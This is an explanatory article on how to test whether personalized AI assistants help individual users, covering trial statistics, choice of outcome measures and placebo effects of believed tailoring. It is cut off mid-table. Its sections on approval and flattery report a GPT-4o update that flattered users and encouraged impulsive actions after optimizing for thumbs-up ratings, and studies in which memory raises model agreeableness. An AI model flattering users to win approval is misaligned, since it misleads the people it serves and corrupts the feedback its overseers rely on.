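# Measuring whether personalized AI assistants help individual users

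## What it means to say that personalization helped a user

Personalization means changing how an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, behaves for a user based on information about that user. The generic version is the same assistant without that information. Many developers see personalization as a way to meet each person's needs better, but finding out whether it does takes an experiment. Doctors have struggled for decades with the similar question of whether a treatment suits a particular patient. Much of the vocabulary for studying whether personalization helps therefore comes from the statistics of clinical trials.

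### How assistants adapt to their users

Developers personalize assistants in four main ways. With stored memory, the software saves facts or summaries from past conversations and gives them to the model at the start of a new one. A profile works similarly, but the information comes from a survey, a form or another application. Users can also write standing instructions, such as a request for short answers; ChatGPT has a "custom instructions" setting for this. Memory, profiles and instructions usually enter through the system prompt, a block of text placed ahead of the conversation, and they leave the model unchanged. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's internal parameters through further training, in this case to match the user's ratings of earlier answers.

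*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) compared an assistant with memory, one with a profile of the user, and a generic one in a five-day trial at Google DeepMind. The 992 participants talked with an assistant about personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. The memory group's assistant had a running summary of the participant's earlier sessions in its system prompt. The profile group's assistant used a description that a language model had written from the participant's answers to a long intake survey, so that a score of 4 out of 5 might become "often stays on task". The control group's assistant retained nothing between sessions. Both personalized groups rated their assistant as more personalized than the control group did, by 0.67 standard deviations with memory and 0.79 with the profile. Ratings of usefulness rose over the five days in all three groups, but they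 did not rise faster with personalization. Users can therefore recognize that an assistant is personalized without finding it more useful.

### Three claims and the evidence for each

A company that says personalization helped may mean that the personalized version is better on average, that it is better because it fits the individual user, or that a particular user is better off with it.

An ordinary randomized trial can support the claim that personalization helps users on average. Researchers randomly assign users to the personalized or the generic version and compare the two groups' mean outcomes. Because assignment is random, the version is the only systematic difference between the groups.

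Evidence of fit is harder to get, because the personalized version usually differs from the generic one in more than the information about the user. Its system prompt is longer and may tell the assistant to refer to the user's situation or adopt a certain tone. If such instructions would help anybody, the gain is real, but the developer could offer it to every user without collecting any data. The DeepMind trial suggests that the instructions can matter by themselves. On the first day, the assistant had no information about users in the memory group, because they had no earlier sessions, but its prompt already contained the guidance on how to personalize. These users reported lower uptake of the assistant's advice than the control group, by about a third of a standard deviation, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest the difference in prompts as a possible reason. To isolate fit, researchers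 need a comparison that keeps the instructions and changes only the information, such as a wrong-profile control, in which the assistant works from somebody else's profile.

Testing the claim about Ana requires observing Ana herself under both versions, on repeated occasions. A randomized experiment of this kind with one person is called an n-of-1 trial. *Causal inference for N-of-1 trials* (Piccininni, Stensrud and colleagues, 2024) argues that an average effect in a population cannot fully inform one person's decision. The average is still a sensible starting point, because it is the best estimate for a specific patient when nobody has information about how that patient responds, as the biostatistician Frank Harrell argues in *Viewpoints on Heterogeneity of Treatment Effect and Precision Medicine* (2018). He adds that advocates of tailoring must prove that customized choices lead to better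 outcomes than choosing whatever works best on average. A good average result may therefore justify offering Ana the personalized version, but it doesn't show whether she benefits from it.

In *The analysis of continuous data from n-of-1 trials using paired cycles*, a tutorial on sets of n-of-1 trials, the medical statistician Stephen Senn (2024) draws similar distinctions for drug trials. He separates five questions: whether the treatment had any effect, what its average effect was, whether the effect was the same for all patients, what it was for each patient, and what it will be in future use. The same data can call for different calculations depending on which question the researcher wants to answer.

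### Potential outcomes

Statisticians define an effect on one person by imagining two outcomes for that person, one under each condition, and they call these the potential outcomes. Let Y be some outcome for which higher values are better. Yᵢ(1) is the outcome that user i would have with the personalized version, and Yᵢ(0) is the outcome that the same user would have, on the same occasion, with the generic version. Three quantities follow, which Kawakami and Tian (2026), in *Beyond Conditional Average Effects*, define in nearly the same terms:

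- The individual effect is τᵢ = Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0).
- The average effect is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], the mean of the individual effects over a group of users.
- The conditional average treatment effect (CATE) is E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x], the average effect among users whose recorded traits X, such as age or occupation, take the value x.

Nobody can observe the effect of personalization on one person on a single occasion. If Ana writes Monday's report with the personalized version, we can't see how she would have done with the generic one. She could write the report again with the generic version, but by then she would know the material. She could use it for Tuesday's report instead, but that is a different task, and she may have slept badly. *Causal Inference in the Age of Decision Medicine* describes the usual solution, which is to follow one person over time under alternating conditions and assume that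 other relevant circumstances stay constant.

This workaround changes what the researcher estimates. In the simplest model of Piccininni and colleagues, the outcome on occasion k is Yₖ = f(Aₖ, U, εₖ), where Aₖ is the treatment in use, U is everything stable about the person that affects the outcome, and εₖ is whatever affects only that occasion. Repeated measurement can recover the average difference between treatments with U held at this person's value, because the noise in εₖ averages out over many occasions. A claim that Ana is better off with the personalized version is best read as a claim about this average, since the effect on any given Monday cannot be observed.

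Because of the missing outcome, it is also a mistake to count every user who improved as a beneficiary. Norbury and Seymour (2018), in *Response heterogeneity*, make this point about psychiatric treatment. Researchers often train prediction software on treated patients they have labeled "responders", but nobody can tell how those patients would have fared in the comparison group. In the DeepMind trial, a participant in the memory group whose usefulness ratings rose from Monday to Friday would look like a beneficiary of memory, but ratings also rose among people without it. The US Food and Drug Administration made the same mistake in a report that charted the percentage of patients for whom various drugs are ineffective. Senn (2014), in *Responder despondency*, traced the chart to a 2001 paper that had compiled its figures from a drug reference book by an unstated method.

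### Four users with the same average

The table uses two imaginary cases to show how average and individual effects can differ. In both, four users each have an hour to write a weekly report, and the outcome is the number of minutes left when they finish. The table gives both potential outcomes for every user, which no real study could observe.

| User | Generic version | Personalized, case A | Effect in case A | Personalized, case B | Effect in case B |
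|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 22 | +2 | 30 | +10 |
| Ben | 22 | 24 | +2 | 28 | +6 |
| Carla | 26 | 28 | +2 | 22 | −4 |
| Dan | 28 | 30 | +2 | 24 | −4 |
| Average | 24 | 26 | +2 | 26 | +2 |

In case A, everyone saves 2 minutes. In case B, Ana saves 10 minutes and Ben saves 6, while Carla and Dan lose 4 each, so the average saving is again (10 + 6 − 4 − 4) / 4 = 2 minutes.

Suppose researchers run a two-group trial with thousands of users of each of these four kinds, and random assignment puts half of each kind in each group. In the generic group, users finish with 20, 22, 26 or 28 minutes left, with a quarter of them at each value. In the personalized group, the values are 22, 24, 28 and 30, again with a quarter at each. These figures are the same in case A and case B, so unless the researchers know something more about the users, they cannot tell from the outcomes whether everybody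 gained a little or half the users lost. Senn illustrates the problem with a thought experiment in which someone draws both outcomes for every patient, then erases one of the two at random. The remaining outcomes are enough to estimate the average effect but not the individual effects.

Unequal effects can make results in the personalized group more spread out, so a common check is to compare the spread of the two groups. *Does evidence support the high expectations placed in precision medicine?*, a review of published trials, found that in most of them the treatment barely changed the variability of outcomes or even reduced it. It concludes that a constant effect is a reasonable assumption for most such trials. However, the check can miss unequal effects. In the table, the spread is identical for both versions, even in case B. The review adds that even if the effect were constant, the same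 choice would not be right for everyone, because people weigh costs and harms differently. In case A, a user who dislikes having conversations stored might reasonably give up the 2 minutes.

Recorded traits can help distinguish the two cases. If the researchers had noted how fast each person worked before the trial, the CATE in case B would be +8 minutes for the slower users, Ana and Ben, and −4 for the faster ones, Carla and Dan. In case A it would be +2 for both groups. A less relevant trait hides the difference. If Ana and Carla work on laptops while Ben and Dan work on phones, the CATE in case B is +3 for laptop users and +1 for phone users, even though half of each group loses time. Kawakami and Tian give a model in which people with identical recorded traits have individual effects of 1 + U, where U follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The CATE is +1,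 yet the treatment harms about 16 percent of them.

Published results are easy to misread in the same way. In slides for a 2019 talk, *A statistical sceptic's view of personalised medicine*, Senn discussed a review of 23 studies and 6,000 patients. After two hours, 59 percent of people who took paracetamol had at most a mild headache, compared with 49 percent on placebo. The usual conclusion is that the drug helped one person in ten. Senn showed by simulation that the same percentages would appear if paracetamol shortened every headache by about a quarter. Everyone would then benefit, but the drug would bring only one headache in ten under the two-hour mark.

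### What personalization has to work with

Outcomes in a trial differ for several reasons, and only one of them makes it useful to treat people differently. Senn (2004), in *Individual response to treatment*, distinguishes four sources of variation, given here with assistants in place of drugs:

- Between treatments: one version produces better outcomes than the other overall.
- Between people: some users do better than others whichever version they have.
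- Person-by-treatment interaction: the difference between the versions is consistently larger, smaller or reversed for some users.
- Within a person: the same user does better on some occasions than on others with the same version.

Differences between people are easy to confuse with the interaction. *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* (Araujo, Julious and Senn, 2016) illustrates the distinction with blood pressure. Some patients have higher blood pressure than others, which is a difference in level. Some may also respond better to one class of drug and some to another, which is an interaction.

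Personal information can help an assistant choose between brief and detailed answers only when users reliably differ in which style works better for them, a pattern called a person-by-treatment interaction. For example, Ana might consistently do better with brief answers and Dan with detailed ones. If brief answers save everybody time, the developer should make them the default, and personal information adds nothing. If Dan works faster than Ana with either style, that fact does not help anyone choose a style for him. If Ana does better with brief answers one day and with detailed ones the next, for no lasting reason, her history is little help in choosing a style for tomorrow.

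The interaction also limits how much personalization can help. Senn (2001), in *Individual therapy*, pointed out that genetic tests can exploit no more than the total interaction between patients and treatments, since patients differ by more than their genes. The same limit applies to a stored profile, which captures only some of the ways users differ. Araujo and colleagues therefore treat the size of the interaction as an indication of whether it is worth looking for traits to personalize on.

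Most trials cannot measure that size, because variation within a person looks just like an interaction when each person tries each treatment only once. Only repeated comparisons in the same people can separate the two. Senn imagines a trial in which 700 of 1,000 patients succeed on a single attempt with a new treatment. The data fit a treatment that always works for 70 percent of patients, but also one that works 70 percent of the time for every patient. His 2019 slides describe a real trial in which 71 asthma patients took two doses of the drug formoterol. Eight of them appeared to respond to the 12-microgram dose but not to the 24-microgram dose. This is biologically very implausible, and Senn attributes it to large variation within patients.

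A personalized assistant behaves differently for each user, whereas everyone in a drug trial takes the same drug. This affects how to read a trial that compares personalized and generic versions. If Ana gets brief answers and Dan gets detailed ones, both may save 2 minutes compared with the generic version. The trial would then find no interaction between user and version, even though the whole gain comes from fitting the answers to each user. Having Ana and Dan swap versions would reveal the interaction that matters, which is between users and particular ways of answering.

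## Choosing outcomes that can differ from engagement and approval

The definition of an individual effect allowed Y to be any outcome for which higher values are better, but researchers running a trial have to choose a specific one. They could count the minutes Ana spends with the assistant, collect her ratings, time her work, or check the results of that work a month later. Personalization can improve one of these outcomes while leaving the others unchanged or making them worse.

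The table orders five outcomes by their distance from the conversation.

| Outcome | Example for Ana | How it can rise while the next one doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Minutes per week in the chat | She keeps chatting out of habit and rates the answers no higher |
| Ratings | A thumbs-up for an answer | She enjoys praise for her draft but can't use it |
| Reported usefulness | Her statement that the assistant saves her time | She feels faster but isn't |
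| Task performance | Minutes needed to finish a report | She finishes sooner but learns less about the subject |
| Later results | Whether she can do next year's harder reports | – |

Later outcomes are usually closer to what people want from an assistant, but they take longer to measure and depend more on things other than the assistant, such as a new manager or a slow month. Companies can collect time spent and ratings automatically from millions of users, so they tend to base their decisions on these measures.

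### What time spent can reveal

A company that sees people using a product more may conclude that they value it more. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a mathematical model to show how this inference can mislead even a company that only wants its users to be happy. The paper compares the company to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of chips. The host might refill the bowl while the guest hopes somebody will take it away.

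In the model, a person goes through a feed of items, such as posts or videos. The person has an impulsive side and a considered side, and the model treats the preferences of the considered side as the person's real ones. It has four quantities:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to the considered side.
- W is the value of whatever else the person could do in that time.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the considered side still wants more.
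- p is the probability that an item appeals to impulse, in which case the person moves on to the next one without deciding to.

A session has two phases. In the first, the person looks at items that the considered side wants. There are 1/(1−q) of these on average, and each brings a net gain of v̄ − W. In the second, the considered side has had enough, but the person continues for as long as the items appeal to impulse. This adds p/(1−p) items on average, and each one costs W in lost time. Therefore:

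- Expected session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)
- Expected benefit = (v̄ − W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

A stronger pull on impulse makes the session longer and the benefit smaller. Suppose that v̄ is 2 and W is 1:

| Version of the feed | q | p | Session length | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 items | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 items | 8 |
| More appealing to impulse | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 items | 2 |

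Both changes lengthen the session from 5 items to 8, so a company that sees only session length can't tell which change it has made. If it keeps raising p, sessions grow to 10 items, where the benefit is zero. Beyond that, the considered side expects a loss and the person stops visiting.

Time spent is an ambiguous measure for assistants, as it is for feeds, although a good assistant may need less of the user's time. If the assistant's memory makes Ana's conversations longer, she may be getting more done, or she may find it harder to leave an assistant that asks about her family.

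Data on long-term use are also hard to interpret. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use was associated with slightly lower well-being, mainly because heavier users spent less time with other people in person. But people who are already isolated may turn to companions, and nearly two-thirds of the original sample did not complete the second survey.

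### Approval and flattery

Unlike engagement, a rating requires the user to judge the answer. But an assistant can earn good ratings by telling users they are right, because people like to hear that. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o that flattered ChatGPT users, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of the main score, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

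Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran an A/B test, which compares versions among real users. The small group that tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but none of the pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users. It completed the release on April 25 and began to reverse it three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI saw cases in which it made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it does so in general.

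Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how flattering advice affects people in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They asked 800 participants to recall a conflict from their own lives and discuss it with an AI model for eight rounds. One version of the model endorsed participants' actions about as often as leading commercial models did, and the other endorsed them less often. After talking with the flattering version, participants rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They nevertheless rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

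Nobody established who was at fault in these conflicts, and the experiment measured intentions to apologize or make amends, not whether anyone did so. A companion experiment with 804 people partly addressed the first limitation by using written dilemmas in which members of an online forum had agreed that the person asking was in the wrong. As before, participants who imagined themselves in that person's place and read a flattering answer felt more justified and preferred the flattering answer.

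Personalization could make this problem worse, because an assistant can use information about a user to predict what they would like to hear. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025, presented at CHI 2026) used two weeks of real conversations from each of 38 students. Five models answered requests for personal advice with and without context from these conversations, and an AI judge assessed whether the answers were overly agreeable. Adding a memory profile, a summary of what the student had talked about, increased agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1.

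Some of the increase may be unrelated to the user. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable, and Gemini 9%, when the researchers supplied invented conversations. An AI judge also can't determine whether the extra agreement harmed anyone. Still, the study gives a reason to distrust ratings, particularly in trials of memory, because memory may raise agreement and agreement raises ratings.

### Feeling faster and being faster

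Researchers can avoid some of these problems by asking users directly whether an assistant helped them, but users may not know, even when the question is as simple as whether they worked faster.

In a 2025 trial by the research organization METR, 16 experienced software developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, some with AI tools and some without. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) recounts that the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 percent, but it increased the time by 19 percent. Afterwards, they still believed AI had cut it by 20 percent. In early 2026, METR reported that newer AI tools probably did speed developers up, although it considered its new estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI.

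People can also underestimate the help they get. In a trial of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot that Lobentanzer reviews, freelancers finished a standard task 56 percent faster but estimated the gain at about 35 percent. Among 252 physicians using software that drafts their notes, 86.5 percent thought they were spending less time on documentation, but these impressions had no overall relationship to the measured change. Users' reports of usefulness can therefore be too high or too low, and a user's belief that an assistant is tailored to them may distort those reports further.

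Performance measures can also miss important effects. In a comparison of 99 clinicians with matched peers, note-taking software cut documentation from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per patient, but the clinicians using it spent more time on records after hours. In another trial in Lobentanzer's review, students who had studied with ChatGPT scored 57.5 percent on a surprise test 45 days later, compared with 68.5 percent for the others. Measuring only how quickly students completed their exercises would have missed this difference. These studies compared AI tools with no AI or with other ways of working, so they provide evidence about outcome measures, not personalization.

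### Trials that followed users outside the chat

A few trials of personalized or AI-enhanced assistants have measured what happened after the conversation. In the largest, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 people in the United Kingdom to 20-minute conversations with GPT-4o. Most participants were in groups that discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and in half of these groups the model had the participant's demographic details and survey answers. A control group talked about hobbies.

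Two to three weeks later, 77.7 percent of people with the personalized version said they had followed its advice, compared with 73.6 percent of those with the non-personalized version, and they also reported higher well-being. But people who had received advice, taken together, were no better off at that point than the control group, who had chatted about their hobbies. Whether the personalized version helped therefore depends on the comparison. The choice of control activity matters in general. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), for example, short chatbot conversations improved well-being compared with writing in a journal.

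In a longer trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being before and after a month of conversations. Personalization, which in this trial meant access to earlier chats, also had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. It did make users more likely to see the AI as a friend than as a tool, according to the summary by Akbulut and colleagues.

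The clearest change in behavior comes from a trial of messages about saving energy. In *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) recruited 233 students in Beijing dormitories, no more than one per room. For five weeks, a chatbot sent every student a weekly report on their electricity and hot-water use. One group got the report as text and another as an image. The third got the image plus suggestions a language model wrote based on the student's profile, recent use and earlier replies.

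Students copied their daily use from the university's meter and billing records. Compared with before the trial, electricity use fell by 32.4 percent in the group with suggestions, 14.1 percent in the text group and 16.0 percent in the image group. Hot water use fell by 14.1, 4.3 and 11.5 percent respectively, but the differences between groups could be due to chance. The electricity result is good evidence that the suggestions changed behavior. It doesn't show that tailoring the suggestions to each student made them work, because no group received generic suggestions of the same kind. Using less electricity was also the researchers' goal, which the students may not have shared.

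*When LLMs Can't Help* (Li, Balloccu and colleagues, 2025) reports a seven-week trial of adding a language model to a nutrition chatbot. One group used the original chatbot, which followed rules to comment on each user's food diary. A second group received messages reworded by a language model, and a third received the reworded messages plus a counseling feature. In a preliminary test, raters preferred the reworded message about 65 percent of the time, but neither feature consistently improved diet or mood among the 81 people who completed the trial. The counseling group used the chatbot on more days, possibly because it sent them a weekly invitation to try the feature. All three groups received personalized comments on their diaries, and the counseling ignored the diary data, so the trial mostly tests the addition of a language model rather than personalization. It still shows that preference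 and use can both increase without a consistent improvement in diet.

*MindfulAgents* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared a personalized meditation app with a version that chose ready-made scripts to match the user's goal. After a two-week course, 62 people could meditate as often as they liked for another two weeks. Users of the personalized app completed 0.94 sessions a day, and the others completed 0.40. The personalized group's scores on a mindfulness questionnaire also improved more, but the groups did not differ significantly in mood, anxiety or sleep. The personalized group's mood did improve over the two weeks, and without the comparison group this would have looked like a benefit.

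With meditation, more use may be real progress toward the goal. The paper cites an estimate that a clinically significant improvement in distress takes about 160 hours of practice. If sessions last 10 minutes, a person would reach that total in a little under three years at the personalized group's pace and in six and a half years at the other group's pace. The two-week trial was too short to show whether the additional sessions would eventually reduce distress, or whether people would keep them up for that long.

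### Fixing the outcome before the trial

A researcher who wants to know whether personalization helps Ana has to begin with what Ana wants. Goal attainment scaling, which Thomas Kiresuk and Robert Sherman introduced in 1968 to evaluate mental health programs, turns a person's own goals into a score. Before the trial, the person describes five possible results for each goal. The expected result scores 0, better results score +1 or +2, and worse ones −1 or −2. Ana might write:

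| Score | Time per weekly report | Corrections her manager requests |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | Under 30 minutes | None |
| +1 | 30 to 49 minutes | 1 |
| 0 | 50 to 69 minutes | 2 or 3 |
| −1 | 70 to 89 minutes | 4 or 5 |
| −2 | 90 minutes or more | 6 or more |

She also gives each goal a weight w. If x is the score on a goal, the usual formula for the total is

T = 50 + 10 Σwx / √((1 − ρ)Σw² + ρ(Σw)²)

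Here ρ is the assumed correlation between goals, conventionally set to 0.3. A total of 50 means she did as well as expected overall, and the denominator keeps totals on a similar scale however many goals a person has.

Suppose Ana finishes in 25 minutes with the personalized version but has to make four corrections. She scores +2 for speed and −1 for corrections. Her total is 50 + 10/1.61, or about 56, if the goals count equally, but exactly 50 if she gives corrections twice the weight of speed. The weights affect the result, so she must choose them before she sees any scores, and preferably before she knows which version she will use first. People also differ in how ambitious their expectations are, so a higher total doesn't mean that Ana did better than Ben. The method is better suited to comparing the two versions for one person, because her scale stays the same.

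The next step is to name one primary outcome before the trial starts. This outcome decides the trial's result, and other measures can only help explain it. A researcher with many measures will otherwise often find one that appears to have improved. The nutrition trial made 18 comparisons between groups on diet, and one of them, for carbohydrates, was statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Even if there were no real differences, 18 independent comparisons would have about a 60 percent chance of producing at least one such result. Li, Balloccu and colleagues rightly gave it little weight. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of a well-being app for students, found that the app helped with some positive moods but had no detectable effect on negative ones. Both findings are informative, but without a primary outcome chosen in advance, a company could advertise the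 first and leave out the second.

The trial should also include a measure taken after the consequences have had time to appear. For advice, *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes voluntary follow-ups, days or weeks later, on users' regret, clarity and progress toward goals. However, people drop out, and follow-ups can intrude on their privacy. If Ana switches between versions every week, a measure taken a month later will also reflect both versions. Researchers then need either a delayed outcome they can trace to a particular week, such as the corrections to that week's report, or separate groups of users who stay with one version.

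Developers can't wait months to evaluate every change, so they will keep substituting quick measures for slow ones. In medicine, these substitutes are called surrogate outcomes, and doctors have learned to be careful with them. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of the late 1980s, heart attack survivors took drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign of sudden death, but more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo.

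A correlation between a quick measure and a slow one isn't enough to justify using the quick one as a substitute. People who meditate more may be calmer, but an app that gets them to meditate more won't necessarily make them calmer. The proper test uses randomized trials that measured both outcomes. Suppose a developer has tested ten memory features in such trials, recording users' ratings on the same day and their goal scores a month later. If the features that raised ratings most also raised goal scores most, ratings are a reasonable guide to an eleventh feature that works in a similar way. If some features raised ratings but lowered goal scores, the developer can't rely on ratings. Even a substitute that passes this test needs occasional rechecking, because a developer who starts to optimize for it may find new ways to raise it that don't help users, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up ratings.

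### The objection from paternalism

Some people will object that researchers should not overrule users. If Ana enjoys the personalized version and keeps using it, a researcher who says it doesn't benefit her is replacing her values with his own. This objection applies to some of the work above. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that a person's considered side is the real one, and the students in Beijing did not choose electricity savings as the measure of success.

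Measuring an outcome doesn't take away anyone's choice. Ana can learn that the personalized version makes her slower and still prefer it because it is pleasant to use. If she uses an assistant for company, enjoyment may even be the right primary outcome. Anderson and colleagues similarly want companies to design a mode that aims at long-term well-being and let users choose it and overrule it. They concede that default settings and option labels would still influence people.

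A second answer is to rely on the user's own judgment, but to ask for it before or after the conversation. Goals that Ana sets beforehand reflect what she wants when the assistant isn't influencing her. Afterward, once she knows how things turned out, she can say whether she would use this version again. If that answer conflicts with the rating she gave during the conversation, it usually deserves more weight because she had more information when she gave it.

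People can judge in retrospect what something was worth to them, but they are less reliable about what happened. Developers in METR's study were wrong about whether AI had saved them time, even after finishing their tasks. Flattery creates a harder problem, because it can change the standard by which people judge. If an assistant persuades a user that a quarrel was the other person's fault, the user may later look back on its advice with satisfaction. Researchers can reduce both problems by showing users the measured results before asking for their judgment, and by comparing that judgment with the goals the users wrote down at the start. If Ana's goals have changed in the meantime, she may have learned something or the assistant may have influenced her, and researchers can't always tell which from the trial.

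## Separating benefit from the belief that a system is tailored

A user may like a personalized assistant because it fits their needs, or because its maker told them that it would. People who believe that something was tailored to them can find that it suits them even when it wasn't, as the psychologist Bertram Forer showed in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949). Forer gave 39 students a personality test and, a week later, gave them all the same description, telling each student that it was based on their answers. He had assembled it mostly from an astrology book, using statements that apply to almost anyone, such as that the reader is sometimes sociable and sometimes reserved, and has a good deal of unused ability. On average, the students rated its accuracy at about 4.3 on a scale from 0 to 5.

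Felt personalization is a user's report that an assistant seems tailored to them, whether or not it is. Forer's students reported strong felt personalization, although the description they read contained no information about them.

The students only judged a text, whereas *Presenting a sham treatment as personalised increases the placebo effect* (Sandra, Olson and colleagues, 2023) tested whether belief in tailoring also makes a treatment seem to work better. A placebo effect is an improvement that comes from receiving a treatment rather than from anything active in it. In the main experiment, 85 healthy adults felt painful heat on the forearm while connected to a machine that had dials and flashing lights but did nothing for pain. Everyone first gave a saliva sample and took a skin test. The experimenters told one group that they were adjusting the machine to these results, and told the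 other that the tests checked eligibility and that the machine worked in general.

To make the machine convincing, the researchers secretly lowered the heat during a first round whenever the machine was on. In the round used for the results, the heat was the same with the machine on or off. Pain ratings fell by 5.8 points out of 100 in the "personalized" group and by 1.4 points in the other group. The assistant who ran the pain test did not know what each person had been told about the machine. It is unclear how being told the machine was personalized had its effect, because the two groups did not differ significantly in how effective they expected the machine to be.

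### Sham AI systems

Pain is a feeling, so changes in people's ratings of it may be all a study can measure, but work also has results that others can check. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) asked people to rearrange jumbled letters into words. The final analysis of the first experiment included 255 people, who all solved the same 20 puzzles. Nothing adapted to anyone, but the researchers told only one group this. They told another group that the difficulty would depend on their mistakes, and a third that an AI would read their stress from a webcam.

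Compared with the control group, people who heard the story about mistakes had higher expectations for their performance and still rated it higher afterwards. The webcam story had no significant effect on either rating. The mistakes group solved 71.1 percent of the puzzles, the webcam group 67.6 percent and the control group 70.6 percent, and these differences could be due to chance.

In the second experiment, each person worked under both conditions, which removes differences between people from the comparison. The 75 people analyzed tried 40 puzzles with the webcam system supposedly on and 40 without it. They expected to solve about 24 with it and 21 without. Afterwards they still thought they had done better with it, but they solved 61.2 percent of the puzzles with the sham AI and 60.8 percent without. People who expected more from the AI tended to gain more when it was "on". But practice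 could have raised both expectations and scores in whichever round came second, so this doesn't show that expectation caused the gain.

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, used a faster task in which a letter flashed up for a twentieth of a second and participants pressed a key to show which of two letters they had seen. Each of the 64 people analyzed did 200 trials with an AI supposedly adjusting the pace to their stress and 200 with it supposedly off. About half had read that the system improved performance, and the rest had read that it made performance worse. Both groups still thought they did better with it. Their estimates from before and after the task averaged 142 correct out of 200 with the AI and 130 without.

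This time performance changed too. With the sham AI on, people responded in 604 milliseconds instead of 611 and were right 90.1 percent of the time instead of 89.4 percent, whichever description they had read. Kloft and colleagues conclude that belief in AI improved performance, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Their statistical model allowed for differences in people's speed, but not in how much the sham AI affected them, which tends to overstate the certainty of an average effect. Based on the effect size they report for speed, a simple test on the 58 people with usable performance data would give a t-value of about 0.9, well below the usual threshold of about 2. Only 27 of the 64 participants later said that they had fully believed in the AI, and the effect was no larger among them.

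The two studies may not conflict. Kosch and colleagues planned their second experiment to detect a difference of about 2.8 percentage points in accuracy, and the difference in the letter task was 0.7 points. The tasks also differ in how much effort can help. Someone who concentrates harder can press a key sooner but may still not find the word in a set of jumbled letters.

Later work has found more evidence of raised expectations than of better performance. In an online follow-up by Kloft and colleagues, 90 people read the negative description and predicted their results without doing the task. They still expected to be faster with the AI, but those who first had to pass a comprehension check no longer expected more correct answers. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), von Felten, Müller and Schöning had 28 people click on targets with an ordinary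 mouse. They described the mouse as AI-assisted in two of the three rounds. Expected performance rose from 3.6 to about 5.6 on a seven-point scale. Speed, accuracy and perceived workload hardly changed, and usability ratings did not improve, though some participants described the "AI" mouse as smoother or faster in interviews. With so few people, the experiment could have missed small effects.

Belief is therefore a bigger threat to trials that rely on ratings than to trials that time the work. But the longest of these experiments lasted little more than an hour, and none involved a conversation. Someone who thinks an assistant is tailored to her may tell it more or follow its advice more often, and either could affect her results.

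### Right profile, wrong profile, no profile

*Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (Kelley, De Cremer and Riedl, 2025) tested a real assistant and included a wrong-profile control. The study recruited 331 people with work experience in design, marketing or product management. Each wrote a 300-to-400-word campaign for a fictional company selling lab-grown steak. Before writing, they all completed personality and creativity tests and answered a chatbot's questions about their work. A language model condensed the test results and answers into a psychological summary and an interview summary.

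The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of GPT-4o. The generic version had no profile (116 people), the personalized version had the participant's own profile (114 people), and the version the paper calls partially personalized had another participant's profile (101 people).

About 90 percent of users said that the assistant seemed tailored to their needs or preferences, whether it had their own profile or somebody else's. So did 72.4 percent of those with the generic version. Some of these users may have assumed that the assistant would use the answers they had just given. They may also have noticed it adapting to them, because its instructions were to build on the user's ideas in similar language.

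The researchers used GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, to score the campaigns from 1 to 10, with no indication of which version had helped write them. They repeated the scoring with other models and ran an analysis that accounted for participants' marketing skills. The table shows each profile group's advantage over the generic group, with the standard error, a measure of uncertainty, in parentheses.

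| Analysis | Own profile | Another participant's profile |
|---|---|---|
| Main judge | +0.59 (0.21) | +0.56 (0.21) |
| Average of four smaller models | +0.35 (0.16) | +0.34 (0.16) |
| Average of three larger models | +0.36 (0.18) | +0.26 (0.17) |
| Main judge, with skills in the analysis | +2.4 (1.1) | +1.4 (1.1) |

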